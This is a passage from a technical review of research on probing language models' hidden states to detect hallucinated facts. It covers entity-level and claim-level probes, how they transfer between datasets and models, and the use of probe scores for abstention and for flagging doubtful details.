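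The results on the 30 test biographies also don't show what the probe detects. Models make more errors about obscure people, and Han and colleagues pooled the claims from all 30 biographies, so a probe could do fairly well by scoring how familiar the person is, much as Wikipedia page views did in Cheang and colleagues' experiment. Computing the AUROC separately for each biography would remove this shortcut.

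#### A long output turned into short statements

This probe is applied to a list of short, tidy sentences, much like the true and false statements that Azaria and Mitchell used, rather than to the original long output. Han and colleagues suggest that the uniform format, in which claims always end in punctuation, helps a linear probe.

The format also makes the hidden states differ from those the model computed while writing, because the original question and the preceding paragraphs are missing. An AUROC of 0.76 therefore shows that a model has some information about a claim's truth when it reads the claim afterwards, but not that the information was available when the model made the error. The results of Obeso and colleagues are better evidence on that point because their probe uses the tokens of the original reply.

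*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) avoids this second reading by training a small network to score claims from the attention patterns of the model that generated them.

The 0.76 and the 0.87 are not directly comparable because the two studies differ in their models, annotators, test subjects and amount of training data, and because an entity is a smaller unit than a claim. Han and colleagues trained each probe on about 1,500 to 4,500 claims.

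### What each design can catch

| Type of error | Entity labels on the original text | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person, article or date | Covered | Covered |
| A false relation between real things | Covered if the annotator marks a suitable span | Covered |
| A conflict with a supplied source | Not covered | Not covered |

Both designs are suited to detecting invented entities, but the entity probe can flag them while the model is still writing, whereas the claim probe needs at least a finished sentence to split into claims.

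False relations are harder to assign to particular tokens. In the sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911", either "Physics" or "1911" could be the mistake, because she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. Labelling rewritten claims avoids this choice, because the whole sentence is false.

Obeso and colleagues handle such cases by letting the annotator mark longer phrases, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", where the senator is real but the stated relation may be false. Most marked spans are shorter. Half have at most five tokens, and 90% have at most 13. They acknowledge that many factual errors are relational and that their method doesn't reliably identify them.

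Some claims can only be judged in context. Whether "He moved to Paris two years later" is true depends on who "he" is and what happened two years earlier. The entity probe can use that information because attention carries it forward from the earlier text. In the other design, the helper model has to write it into the claim. If it gets the person or the date wrong, the probe scores a claim that wasn't in the original reply.

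Neither design covers hallucination defined as conflict with a source. Obeso and colleagues' annotator checks details against the web, so a summary that contradicts its source article but is true would count as supported. Han and colleagues' probe has no access to the article.

Datasets with labels for such conflicts exist, but they differ in what annotators marked. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six human-annotated datasets, some labelled for such conflicts and others for factual errors. In summaries, annotators marked an average of 3% of words as hallucinated in one dataset and 47% in another, partly because the guidelines and the models that wrote the summaries differed. A detector trained on one dataset had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87 on that dataset's question-answering task and 0.37 on open-ended questions. Huang and Lane did not test hidden-state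 probes, but a probe trained on a single set of labels could have the same problem.

### Later work

Several groups have since reported higher scores, though not always on the same task. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small nonlinear network. This raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact replies from Qwen2.5 7B, but the linear probe did slightly better on another test set.

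Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, trained a network of about 25 million parameters to find the spans in a reply and score them in one pass. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.94 on five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The labels come from sampling more replies and measuring how often they fail to support the original statement, so an error that the model repeats every time would count as certain. The AUROC therefore measures how well the network predicts the model's consistency, which may be easier to read from hidden states than truth is.

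*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) extends token-level labelling to mistakes in mathematical reasoning. Its detectors are separate language models that read the finished solution, so they don't show what is in the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution. On flawed solutions, the detectors had a token-level F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7.

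Prasad and colleagues also labelled entities for factual accuracy, on a larger scale. They ran Gemma 3 12B on the LongFact++ prompts and collected labels for about five million entities. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each entity twice by web search, and they kept a label only if both checks agreed. One probe finds the entities, and another uses the hidden states of all of an entity's tokens to estimate whether it is false. Both probes are small attention networks and therefore nonlinear.

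The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on entities whose boundaries Gemini had already marked. In use, the first probe has to find the boundaries itself, a step that Obeso and colleagues' evaluation leaves out. When it did so on replies from a further-trained version of Gemma, 85% to 88% of the flagged details were unsupported, and the probes caught 56% to 61% of all unsupported details. The original Gemma's replies contained about 63 details each, of which 17 or 18 were false. The probes caught about 11 of these and raised roughly one false alarm per reply.

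The probe wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other details, which is a low rate of false alarms. However, Gemini also labelled the test data, using the same instructions as for training, so if the probe had learned some of Gemini's mistakes, repeating them would count as correct.

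## Transfer from short answers to long outputs

Labelling a trivia answer only requires comparing it with a reference answer, but labelling a long reply takes a web search for almost every name and date. Researchers could avoid most of those searches if a probe trained on trivia also worked on long replies. Obeso and colleagues tested this in what appears to be the only published experiment that trains a probe on short answers alone and tests it on multi-paragraph text.

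### Training on one kind of text and testing on the other

The researchers trained some linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only on TriviaQA answers and others only on LongFact replies, then tested each probe on both datasets. They varied the number of training examples and ran every setting with three random seeds. They scored entities as in their main experiments, treating the answer as the only entity on TriviaQA.

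On TriviaQA, the probes trained on long replies trailed the probes trained on TriviaQA by less than 0.05 AUROC. On LongFact, the probes trained on TriviaQA improved with more data but stayed about 0.10 below the probes trained on long replies at every training size. (The paper's figure caption gives this gap as less than 0.10, while an earlier version, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025), gives about 0.10 in both the text and the caption.) Obeso and colleagues conclude that monitoring long text well requires long text in the training data.

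Whether a transferred probe is useful depends on its actual score, not the gap, and the main results let us estimate that score. In those results, linear probes trained on both kinds of text scored 0.92 on TriviaQA and 0.85 on LongFact. The researchers found that training on a mixture worked best overall, so probes trained only on the matching kind of text probably score about the same or slightly lower. Subtracting the gaps from these scores gives the estimates in the second row below.

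| AUROC with Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on both kinds of text | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe trained only on the other kind (estimate) | 0.87 or more | about 0.75 |
| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Perplexity here is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely token in the entity. It needs no labels or access to hidden states, and on long replies it detects errors about as well as a probe trained on trivia is estimated to. The probe might still catch different errors, but used alone it seems to have no advantage over the output probabilities.

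Transfer from long replies to short answers also looks less impressive next to the baselines. A probe trained on long replies may reach only 0.87 on TriviaQA, where entropy reaches 0.94. Results could differ for Llama 3.3 70B, whose probe beat entropy on TriviaQA by 0.95 to 0.84, but the researchers report the transfer experiment only for the 8B model.

The two training sets may also have differed in size more than the number of examples suggests. A TriviaQA example has one labelled answer, whereas a LongFact reply has many labelled entities. Prasad and colleagues counted about 65 details per reply with a different model and similar prompts. If an example means a whole reply, 1,000 examples provide 1,000 labels for the trivia probe and tens of thousands for the LongFact probe. The trivia probes were still improving with more data, so part of the 0.10 gap may reflect the amount of data. Training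 on one randomly chosen entity per long reply would settle this.

### Replications and reasoning traces

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* repeats only the easier half of the experiment, transfer from long replies to short answers. It trained probes on labelled LongFact replies and tested them on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, where a linear probe scored 0.83 and a small nonlinear network 0.92. These figures should be treated with caution because the paper's results table gives the same value for AUROC and accuracy in every row that has both, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The table also gives perplexity an AUROC of 0.30 on TriviaQA, which is worse than guessing, whereas the earlier experiment found 0.90 for the same model. Han and colleagues studied larger models, but they trained their probes on claims from long replies and so did not test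 transfer from short answers.

Researchers have also trained probes on long reasoning traces. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) analysed more than 10,000 traces with over 200,000 steps, about a fifth of them hallucinated. Its detector, which follows a trace step by step, classified 78% of the traces correctly. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trained probes on the outputs of single attention heads to judge steps in school mathematics problems, and the best heads reached 85% accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the wrong steps for that experiment, so the probes could have learned to recognise its style.

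Both studies used probes trained on reasoning, so they don't show whether a probe trained on short factual answers would work on reasoning. Obeso and colleagues came closest to testing this when they ran their probe on MATH, but they had trained it on long replies as well as trivia. With little extra work, they could also have run the probes trained only on TriviaQA on the same MATH solutions.

The direct evidence on transfer from short answers to long text therefore comes from one research group, which tested one model with 8 billion parameters on one pair of datasets. Two other studies help explain why this transfer might fail, though they don't test it.

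### A false statement earlier in the conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, studied what happens when other text follows a false statement. They put 5,202 true and false statements, such as "Paris is in Italy", on six topics into three kinds of short conversation that end with an assistant making the statement. They then made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after it. The paper uses "lie" to mean any false statement. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Ministral 8B Instruct, neither of which had written the conversations.

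Their linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of the conversation. To make sure it hadn't simply learned a topic, they always tested it on a topic left out of training. They also subtracted the average hidden state for each format and topic, which removes any overall shift between formats. A failure therefore has to come from the direction itself rather than a badly placed threshold.

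Probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the statement, but very poorly on longer ones. Training on short conversations instead of single statements didn't help. The problem occurred at every layer tested, and also with a probe from earlier work designed to generalise better.

They suspected that after the small talk, the last token no longer attends much to the false statement, so they ended every conversation, in training and testing, by asking the model in fixed wording whether the conversation contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to longer conversations in all three formats and both models, but it slightly lowered accuracy among the short ones.

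A control phrase that asked the model to count the letters in the conversation also helped, though less than the question about lies. Some of the improvement therefore comes from giving every text the same ending, and the rest from asking the model about truthfulness. Poulis and colleagues also found that an instruction to judge correctness affects how well probes transfer.

The failure depends on the probe reading the last token. In these models, each hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so small talk added later can't change the hidden states at the false statement. A probe that read the end of the statement would get the same input from the short and long versions, and would work equally well on both. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens did not run this comparison, but the result follows from the architecture as long as the text up to the end of the statement is the same.

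For this reason, their result can't explain the gap on LongFact, where the probe reads the tokens of the entity itself. It does rule out taking a probe trained on the last token of short answers and applying it to the last token of a long reply. The closing phrase doesn't solve this problem, because it produces one verdict for the whole text, and a reply with dozens of details will nearly always contain some false ones.

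The method is also limited in practice because subtracting the average for each format requires a batch of similar conversations. The probe therefore can't classify a single new conversation without a separately fitted threshold. The paper acknowledges this and notes that its experiments used only simple falsehoods and small models.

### Fabricated citations

A long output also mixes different kinds of detail. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe for one kind of detail works on another. They asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics and got about 108,000. For each reference, they checked the title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) against the OpenAlex database, and used a model with web search to resolve doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93%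 of them.

The probing experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers put tags around the fields of each reference, ran the text through the model again, and trained a separate linear probe on the tokens of each field. They kept all references on a topic together in either the training or the test set and used equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the reference field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other fields. A probe that detected invented authors was therefore nearly useless for detecting a wrong title in the same reference.

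This is surprising because errors in different fields of a reference tend to occur together. When the model had to produce 15 references at once, 13.1% of them had the right authors and 8.0% were entirely correct. So at least 61% of the references with the right authors also had the right title, compared with 40% of all references. A probe that detected whether the model was recalling a real paper should have worked at least moderately well on every field.

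Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. The probes may instead have learned cues that have little to do with truth. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, where a hidden state still reflects mainly the token itself and its neighbours. At that depth, the probe could have learned that the model gets some years wrong more often than others, which wouldn't help with titles. The author probe may have learned to recognise a few famous names, since the same well-known papers can appear under several topics.

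The researchers also changed the activity of neurons they had selected for each field, and the results suggest some overlap between fields. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold reduced correct titles from 76% to 5%, but also reduced correct years from 49% to 11%. Such a strong intervention may simply damage recall in general. Switching the same neurons off raised correct titles to 83% and correct years to 55%, but with only about 100 references per condition, gains this small could be due to chance.

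Transfer between fields was noticeably better when Chen and colleagues repeated the probing experiment on Mistral Small 24B, so the result also depends on the model. Training a probe on four fields and testing it on the fifth would be a fairer search for a shared signal, but they did not do this.

### Possible causes of the gap

Several differences between trivia answers and long replies could produce the gap of 0.10, and nobody has tested their effects separately. Most of these tests would need little or no new annotation, because Obeso and colleagues have released their labelled replies.

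#### Which token and layer the probe reads

Token choice matters a great deal in other experiments, including those on exact answer tokens, but it is a less likely cause here because both probes read all the entity's tokens and take the highest score. However, a trivia answer is usually a bare name, while a labelled span in a long reply can be a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". A probe trained on trivia has seen few words like "elected" or "in" inside a span, and a high score on just one of them is enough to flag the phrase. Comparing the two probes only on spans of one to three tokens would show how much this matters.

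The choice of layer could also affect transfer. The researchers used a single late layer, and the best layer for detecting errors in one kind of text may not be the best for transfer. Poulis and colleagues report that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. Repeating the transfer experiment at every layer would take little compute.

#### Earlier text and earlier errors

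When a model writes the fortieth detail of a biography, its hidden states also reflect the preceding paragraphs. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* how much a truthfulness direction can change because of earlier text. They trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell right from wrong answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then asked the questions again after a conversation.

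In one test, a user said it was "opposite day" and told the model to give the opposite of each real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe scored wrong answers above right ones. The direction had evidently tracked which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. The researchers added examples with the opposite-day instruction to the training data to make a new probe ignore the instruction.

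The new probe worked roughly as well as before on general science questions in two other conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model comes to describe itself as a god. But its scores reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation. The reversal occurred in all the layers where the probe worked at all, even though another model had written the text. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

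These were extreme conversations, and an ordinary biography is unlikely to reverse a probe's output. But the affected facts were the ones each conversation was about, and most claims in a long reply are also about its subject. If a reply starts by giving a chemist the wrong nationality, a probe might then classify a false claim about the chemist's military service in that country as true.

Earlier errors seem to have little effect on the accuracy of what follows. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. To test whether errors cause more errors, they changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. In the second sentence, 91.5% of facts were supported,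 compared with 92.0% after the original opening. Across all later sentences, accuracy was slightly higher after the altered opening.

The length of the earlier text did not affect accuracy either. A 200-word section on a person's career stayed about 92.5% accurate whether about 100 or over 400 words came before it. Accuracy fell when the model had to write more on one topic. It was 2 to 3 percentage points higher when the model covered two topics in 200 words each than when it covered each in 400. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. Chen and colleagues found something similar in lists of references, where the first two were more reliable than the rest.

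GPT-4o's hidden states are not public, so these experiments could not test what a probe would detect. A probe could fail in long contexts even if the model's accuracy stayed the same. To isolate the effect of context, one could present the same trivia question and answer in four cases: with no text before them, after 500 words on another subject, and after 500 words on the same subject with and without planted errors. If context does not affect the probe, one trained on trivia should give the answer similar scores in all four cases. One could also apply that probe to the rewritten claims of Han and colleagues, which contain the details of a long reply without the surrounding text.

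#### The mix of entity types

Dates, people and organisations are the most common labelled entities in the long replies, which also contain quantities, percentages and citations. Trivia answers are more often names of people, places or works. If truthfulness directions differ between kinds of detail as much as they did between citation fields in Qwen, a probe trained on trivia would miss many errors in dates and numbers.

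Obeso and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their probes, trained on all types of entity together, performed about equally well on each type, so one linear probe can cover every type when the training data include them all. The paper doesn't break down results by entity type for the probes trained only on TriviaQA. If the mix of entity types causes the gap, the gap should be small for people's names and large for dates and quantities. If it is the same for every type, something else causes it.

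#### The difficulty of the question

A probe trained on trivia can score well by recognising hard questions. This is especially easy here because the researchers kept only questions that the model got consistently right or consistently wrong, so the question alone almost always determines the label.

Every detail in a long reply follows from the same prompt, so recognising a hard prompt can't help a probe tell true details from false ones within that reply. It can only help rank details from different replies. This might explain much of the asymmetry in transfer. A probe trained on long replies has to learn differences between individual details, which should still be useful on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia doesn't have to learn them.

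Computing the AUROC separately within each long reply would test this explanation, which predicts a larger gap there than in the pooled data. Another option is to train the probe on trivia questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so that each question has both correct and incorrect answers. Servedio and colleagues' probes were less than 60% accurate on such answers, so there may be little for the probe to learn from.

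#### Label noise

The labels for long replies are much less reliable than those for trivia, but random mistakes in the test labels would make the gap look smaller, not larger. Let a be the share of entities labelled "hallucinated" that are really false, and b the share of those labelled "supported" that are really false. If the mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

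Suppose 30 of 100 entities are false, and the annotator flags all 30 but also flags 11 of the 70 true ones, about the false-alarm rate in the audit with planted errors. Then a is 30/41, or 0.73, and b is 0. A measured gap of 0.10 would correspond to a true gap of about 0.14.

Systematic mistakes by the annotator, such as flagging true but obscure details, could widen the gap between the two probes, because a probe trained on the annotator's labels can learn to reproduce those mistakes, while a probe trained on trivia isn't exposed to them. Having people check a few hundred entities from the LongFact test set, and scoring both probes against their verdicts, would show how much of the gap comes from the annotator's mistakes.

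#### How common errors are

The researchers balanced the trivia dataset so that half of the answers are wrong, whereas errors are usually less common in long replies. This difference can't directly explain the gap in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of wrong items. Training on balanced data could still slightly affect the probe's direction. Training a probe on trivia data in which only a fifth of the answers are wrong could test this.

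The frequency of errors matters much more when choosing a threshold. On LongFact, the linear probe trained on both kinds of text detected 59% of the labelled errors at a 10% false-positive rate. If half of the entities were wrong, about 85% of the probe's flags would be correct, but if a fifth were wrong, only about 60% would be. A threshold that works well on balanced trivia can therefore produce far too many false alarms on long text, even if the probe's AUROC is the same.

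## Detecting errors in text written by another model

A probe may detect errors in a model's own text because the model has knowledge about itself, or because it can recognize errors regardless of who wrote the text. To separate these explanations, researchers give the text to a second model and train a probe on that model's hidden states. If this probe does as well as one trained on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, self-knowledge isn't needed to explain the result.

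A model computes the same hidden states whether it writes a text or reads it after the same prompt. Any advantage it has over another model in detecting errors in its own text must therefore come from its weights, which determine which facts it has learned and how well. Two models with similar training will have learned many of the same facts, but not all.

### Facts about the world

Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter probe for each of five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on that model's own long replies. When they ran each probe on the other models' replies, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model results. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, which implies that a large model's probe can outperform a small model's own probe on the small model's text. Every probe also did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest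 that small models lack the information needed to identify correct claims in large models' text.

Larger models had more adapter weights to train, which may account for part of their lead as readers. Because the experiment used adapters, it also doesn't show that plain linear probes would transfer equally well.

A signal that models share also does not have to concern truth. Most models make more errors about obscure subjects, so a probe that detects unfamiliar names in the reading model's hidden states would detect errors in almost any other model's text.

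Han and colleagues applied their claim probes across models too. These are the AUROCs on biographies:

| Writer | Read by Llama 3B | Read by Llama 8B | Read by Llama 70B | Read by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Llama 70B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 | – |
| Llama 405B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

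The 8B and 70B models detected errors in the 405B model's biographies as well as the 405B model did. However, all three models read only rewritten claims from the biographies, so this comparison would miss any extra information in the 405B model's hidden states while it was writing the biographies.

Larger readers did better on GPT-4o mini's claims but not on an older set of human-annotated biographies, so performance evidently depends on more than size. On the biographies written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the 8B reader scored 0.73, the 70B reader 0.70 and Gemma 2 9B 0.61.

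In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token where a false span begins. They trained several nonlinear classifiers on combined hidden states from ten components of the model. Since only about 2% of tokens start a false span, they mainly report PR-AUC, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls. Random guessing would score about 0.02. On question-answering text written by SmolLM2 1.7B, classifiers scored 0.36 using SmolLM2's own hidden states and 0.47 using those of Gemma 2 2B. Gemma is the more capable model, so the difference may only reflect its greater knowledge.

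### Conflicts with a source

When an error contradicts a supplied text, a model that didn't write the output has all the evidence it needs to detect it. Its success is then less surprising, and is weaker evidence that models know when they themselves hallucinate.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave Gemma 2 models a news article followed by a summary and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop. The probe's F1 score was 0.97 to 0.99. But the false sentences came from an OpenAI model that had been told to invent a detail, so the probe may have learned to recognise such inventions. As a harder test, they used stories whose last sentence may contradict the plot, such as one in which a bald character goes for a haircut. F1 was 0.75 with the 9B model and 0.84 with the 27B model. If half the endings are contradictory, flagging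 every story would give an F1 of 0.67.

The researchers also claim that the direction controls hallucination. They added the probe's direction to Gemma 2 2B's hidden states as it began to summarise an article. The summaries contained a hallucination 86% of the time at the strongest positive setting, compared with 35% at the strongest negative setting. However, 84% of the summaries at the negative setting were repetitive, which leaves less room for invented details. The passages of ordinary web text with the lowest probe scores were also full of repetition, so the direction may partly track repetition. The probe came from the same model that the researchers steered, so the experiment doesn't show that a direction found in one model would control hallucination in another.

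*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used naturally occurring errors from RAGTruth, where people had marked unsupported passages in answers by six models. The researchers ran the source, question and answer through four reader models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged each reader model's hidden states over the answer and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer contained any unsupported content. The AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894. Removing the answers written by one of the six models from the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

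Pooling the six writers' answers makes the task easier because recognising the writer helps predict errors, which occur in 9% of GPT-4's answers and 56% of Mistral 7B's. Within a single writer's answers, the best reader's AUROC averaged 0.857. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the pooled result.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each reader model directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported. The replies had an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, though they tried just one prompt. Models' reports on their own answers can also be less accurate than probes. Since the same gap appears when a model judges text another model wrote, the gap alone is not evidence of hidden self-knowledge.

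They did not train a probe on any writer's own hidden states, so their study can't show whether a writer has an advantage in detecting its own errors. Gupta and Buscaldi made that comparison on RAGTruth questions answered by Mistral 7B, with the much smaller SmolLM2 as the reader. The best PR-AUC was 0.242 for SmolLM2 and 0.221 for Mistral, which is best treated as a tie. The test data contained only 57 starts of false spans, and the researchers trained each classifier once. SmolLM2 led only with classifiers that model which label tends to follow which, and Mistral led with the two simpler ones. In a separate check on SmolLM2's own text, replacing the chosen layers with random ones raised one classifier's PR-AUC by 0.05, more than twice the gap between the two models.

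### Near-chance results on the writer's own hidden states

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* found almost no signal of hallucination in the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. It trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to score every word of the RAGTruth answers these models had written, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.543 and 0.574. Probing each of Llama's 32 layers separately didn't help. A recurrent network, which also uses neighbouring words, reached 0.637 and 0.631. The same kind of network reached 0.770 and 0.833 with 33 features computed without the writing model, such as whether a word occurs in the source and whether another model finds a contradiction. The paper concludes that the model does not "know" it is hallucinating.

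Other token-level probes on the writer's own hidden states scored far higher:

| Study | Kind of error | What the probe scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, linear | Facts about the world | An entity, by its highest token | 0.85–0.87 |
| Gupta and Buscaldi, nonlinear | Facts about the world | First token of a false span | 0.90 |
| Gupta and Buscaldi, nonlinear | Facts about the world | Later tokens of the span | 0.72 |
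| *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion*, linear | Conflict with a source | Every word | 0.54–0.57 |

The labels may explain much of the difference. RAGTruth's annotators marked both contradictions of the source and additions that the source doesn't support. An added detail may still be true, and a probe that tracks truth would then be scored as wrong for accepting it. The low scores therefore don't show that the models lack information about truth.

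Results also depend on the unit being scored. In the RAGTruth experiment, a word counts as hallucinated if more than half of its characters fall inside a marked span, and the median span is five words long. The probe therefore has to flag harmless words such as "in" when they fall inside a span and leave them unflagged elsewhere. By contrast, Obeso and colleagues' probe needs only one high-scoring token per false entity. The drop from 0.90 to 0.72 after the first token in Gupta and Buscaldi's results also suggests that the signal is weaker in much of a false span.

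The choice of models is a less likely explanation. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a nonlinear network trained by Gupta and Buscaldi on Mistral 7B's own hidden states found 42% of the later tokens in hallucinated spans, with a precision of 49%, although only 5% of all tokens belonged to that class. It therefore wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the rest. Using these yes/no verdicts as the only score gives an AUROC of

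(1 + 0.42 − 0.024) / 2 ≈ 0.70

So the hidden states of the model that wrote the text contain a usable signal on this benchmark. The remaining differences are that the network was nonlinear and that the test left out RAGTruth's other two tasks, including summarisation, which was the hardest task for the 33 external features.

Scoring whole answers is easier still, because a detector can classify an answer correctly without locating the error. Rathmayr and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.803 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on RAGTruth answers by Llama models, using hidden states from the model that wrote each answer. One could test how much the unit of scoring matters by scoring the near-chance probes only on names, dates and numbers.

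### Private access or a reader's judgement

The cross-model results are consistent with a signal about the text and the world that any well-trained model can compute when it reads the text. They don't rule out that the model that wrote the text also has private access to its own uncertainty. If two models have learned mostly the same facts, the reading model's uncertainty will be a good substitute for the writing model's, and probes on the two models will score about the same even if each probe relies entirely on its own model's private information.

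*Masked by Consensus* deals with this by testing on questions that one model answers correctly and another doesn't. It uses hidden states at the end of the question, from either the model being tested or another model, to predict whether the tested model will answer correctly. The main experiments use Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Across all questions, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On the factual questions where only one was right, a model's own states predicted its success better in every combination of model and dataset. They had no such advantage in mathematics.

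This is the best evidence for private access, but the effect is small. When the paper added a 32B model as a possible reader, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC for the three smaller models at their best layers. The published figures imply that the smaller models' own probes scored only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions, where guessing would score 0.5.

The test also puts the reader at a disadvantage. During training, the reader's probe can learn that the writer usually answers correctly when the reader does. This pattern never holds on the test questions, so it pushes the probe's score in the wrong direction. The gap therefore overstates what the writer's states add. Still, at least one of the two models must have private information, because a signal based only on the question's general difficulty would not produce a gap.

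The advantage was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from recalling stored facts. That would also explain why there was no advantage in mathematics, if a problem's difficulty depends more on its structure than on what a particular model has memorised.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU exam questions were correct. Unlike the probes above, these models saw the answers they judged. Neither model had an advantage on its own answers, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. General ability mattered more than having written the answer. But the comparison did not isolate questions where the models differed, so shared knowledge could again have hidden a signal available only to the model that wrote the answer.

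Another approach is to separate a model's judgement of whether an answer is correct from whether it actually is. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, selected cases where four models with up to 14 billion parameters confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Directions computed from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. A direction for the model's own judgement transferred between mathematics and factual recall in every model, while a direction for actual correctness did worse than chance.

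This supports the view that probes largely detect a judgement about the answer. The selection of cases exaggerates the result, because judgement and correctness are exact opposites in these cases, so a probe that combines both will fail if judgement has more weight. The result also doesn't show where the judgement comes from. A model may endorse an answer because of what it alone has memorised or because of what most models have learned.

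A more decisive experiment would combine these designs. Researchers could take the labelled replies that Obeso and colleagues released and ask both the model that wrote them (the writer) and another model of similar ability (the reader) a direct question about each entity. They could keep the entities on which only one model answers correctly, then train a linear probe on each model's hidden states for the same text. If the probes detect a judgement formed by reading the text, each should do best on facts its own model gets right, regardless of which model wrote the text. If they detect uncertainty that only the writer has, the writer's probe should still do better than the reader's on the writer's guesses, even about facts that only the reader gets right.

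## Using probe scores to abstain and to change outputs

A system can respond to a high probe score by withholding the answer, marking the doubtful detail for the reader, or trying to make the model write something else.

### Declining to answer

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA. They scored every token as the model wrote its reply. If any score passed a threshold, they stopped the model and replaced its reply with an abstention such as "I don't know". At a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 19.1% of the questions, down from 76.1%. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 27.9% to 50.4%.

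Multiplying these percentages gives the outcome for 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removes 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. This matches the researchers' own estimate that meaningfully reducing hallucinations means losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for most users. By the same calculation, the four smaller models they tested lose 46% to 71% of their right answers. With Qwen2.5 7B, nearly nine in ten of the remaining answers are wrong.

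With Llama 3.3 70B, abstaining withholds 116 right answers and 454 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. That condition is easily met in medicine. But Obeso and colleagues don't compare the probe with a threshold on token probability, which often does about as well on short answers.

The method reached an AUROC of 0.98 on TriviaQA, but that test left out the uncertain cases. On SimpleQA, the model may be unsure even of many answers it gets right, which could explain why the system loses correct answers there. The system also reacts to a high score anywhere in the reply, even on words outside the answer.

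### Flagging details in a long reply

Stopping at the first high score wouldn't work for long replies. Suppose a reply contains 50 details, all true, and the probe has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of finishing the reply without one is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. It makes more sense to flag individual details and let the model continue.

On LongFact, the linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B catches 65% of the labelled errors at a 10% false-positive rate. How far a reader can trust its flags depends on how common errors are:

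| Out of 1,000 details | If 100 are false | If 300 are false |
|---|---|---|
| False and flagged | 65 | 195 |
| True and flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 42% | 74% |
| False and not flagged | 35 | 105 |
| Share of unflagged details that are false | 4% | 14% |

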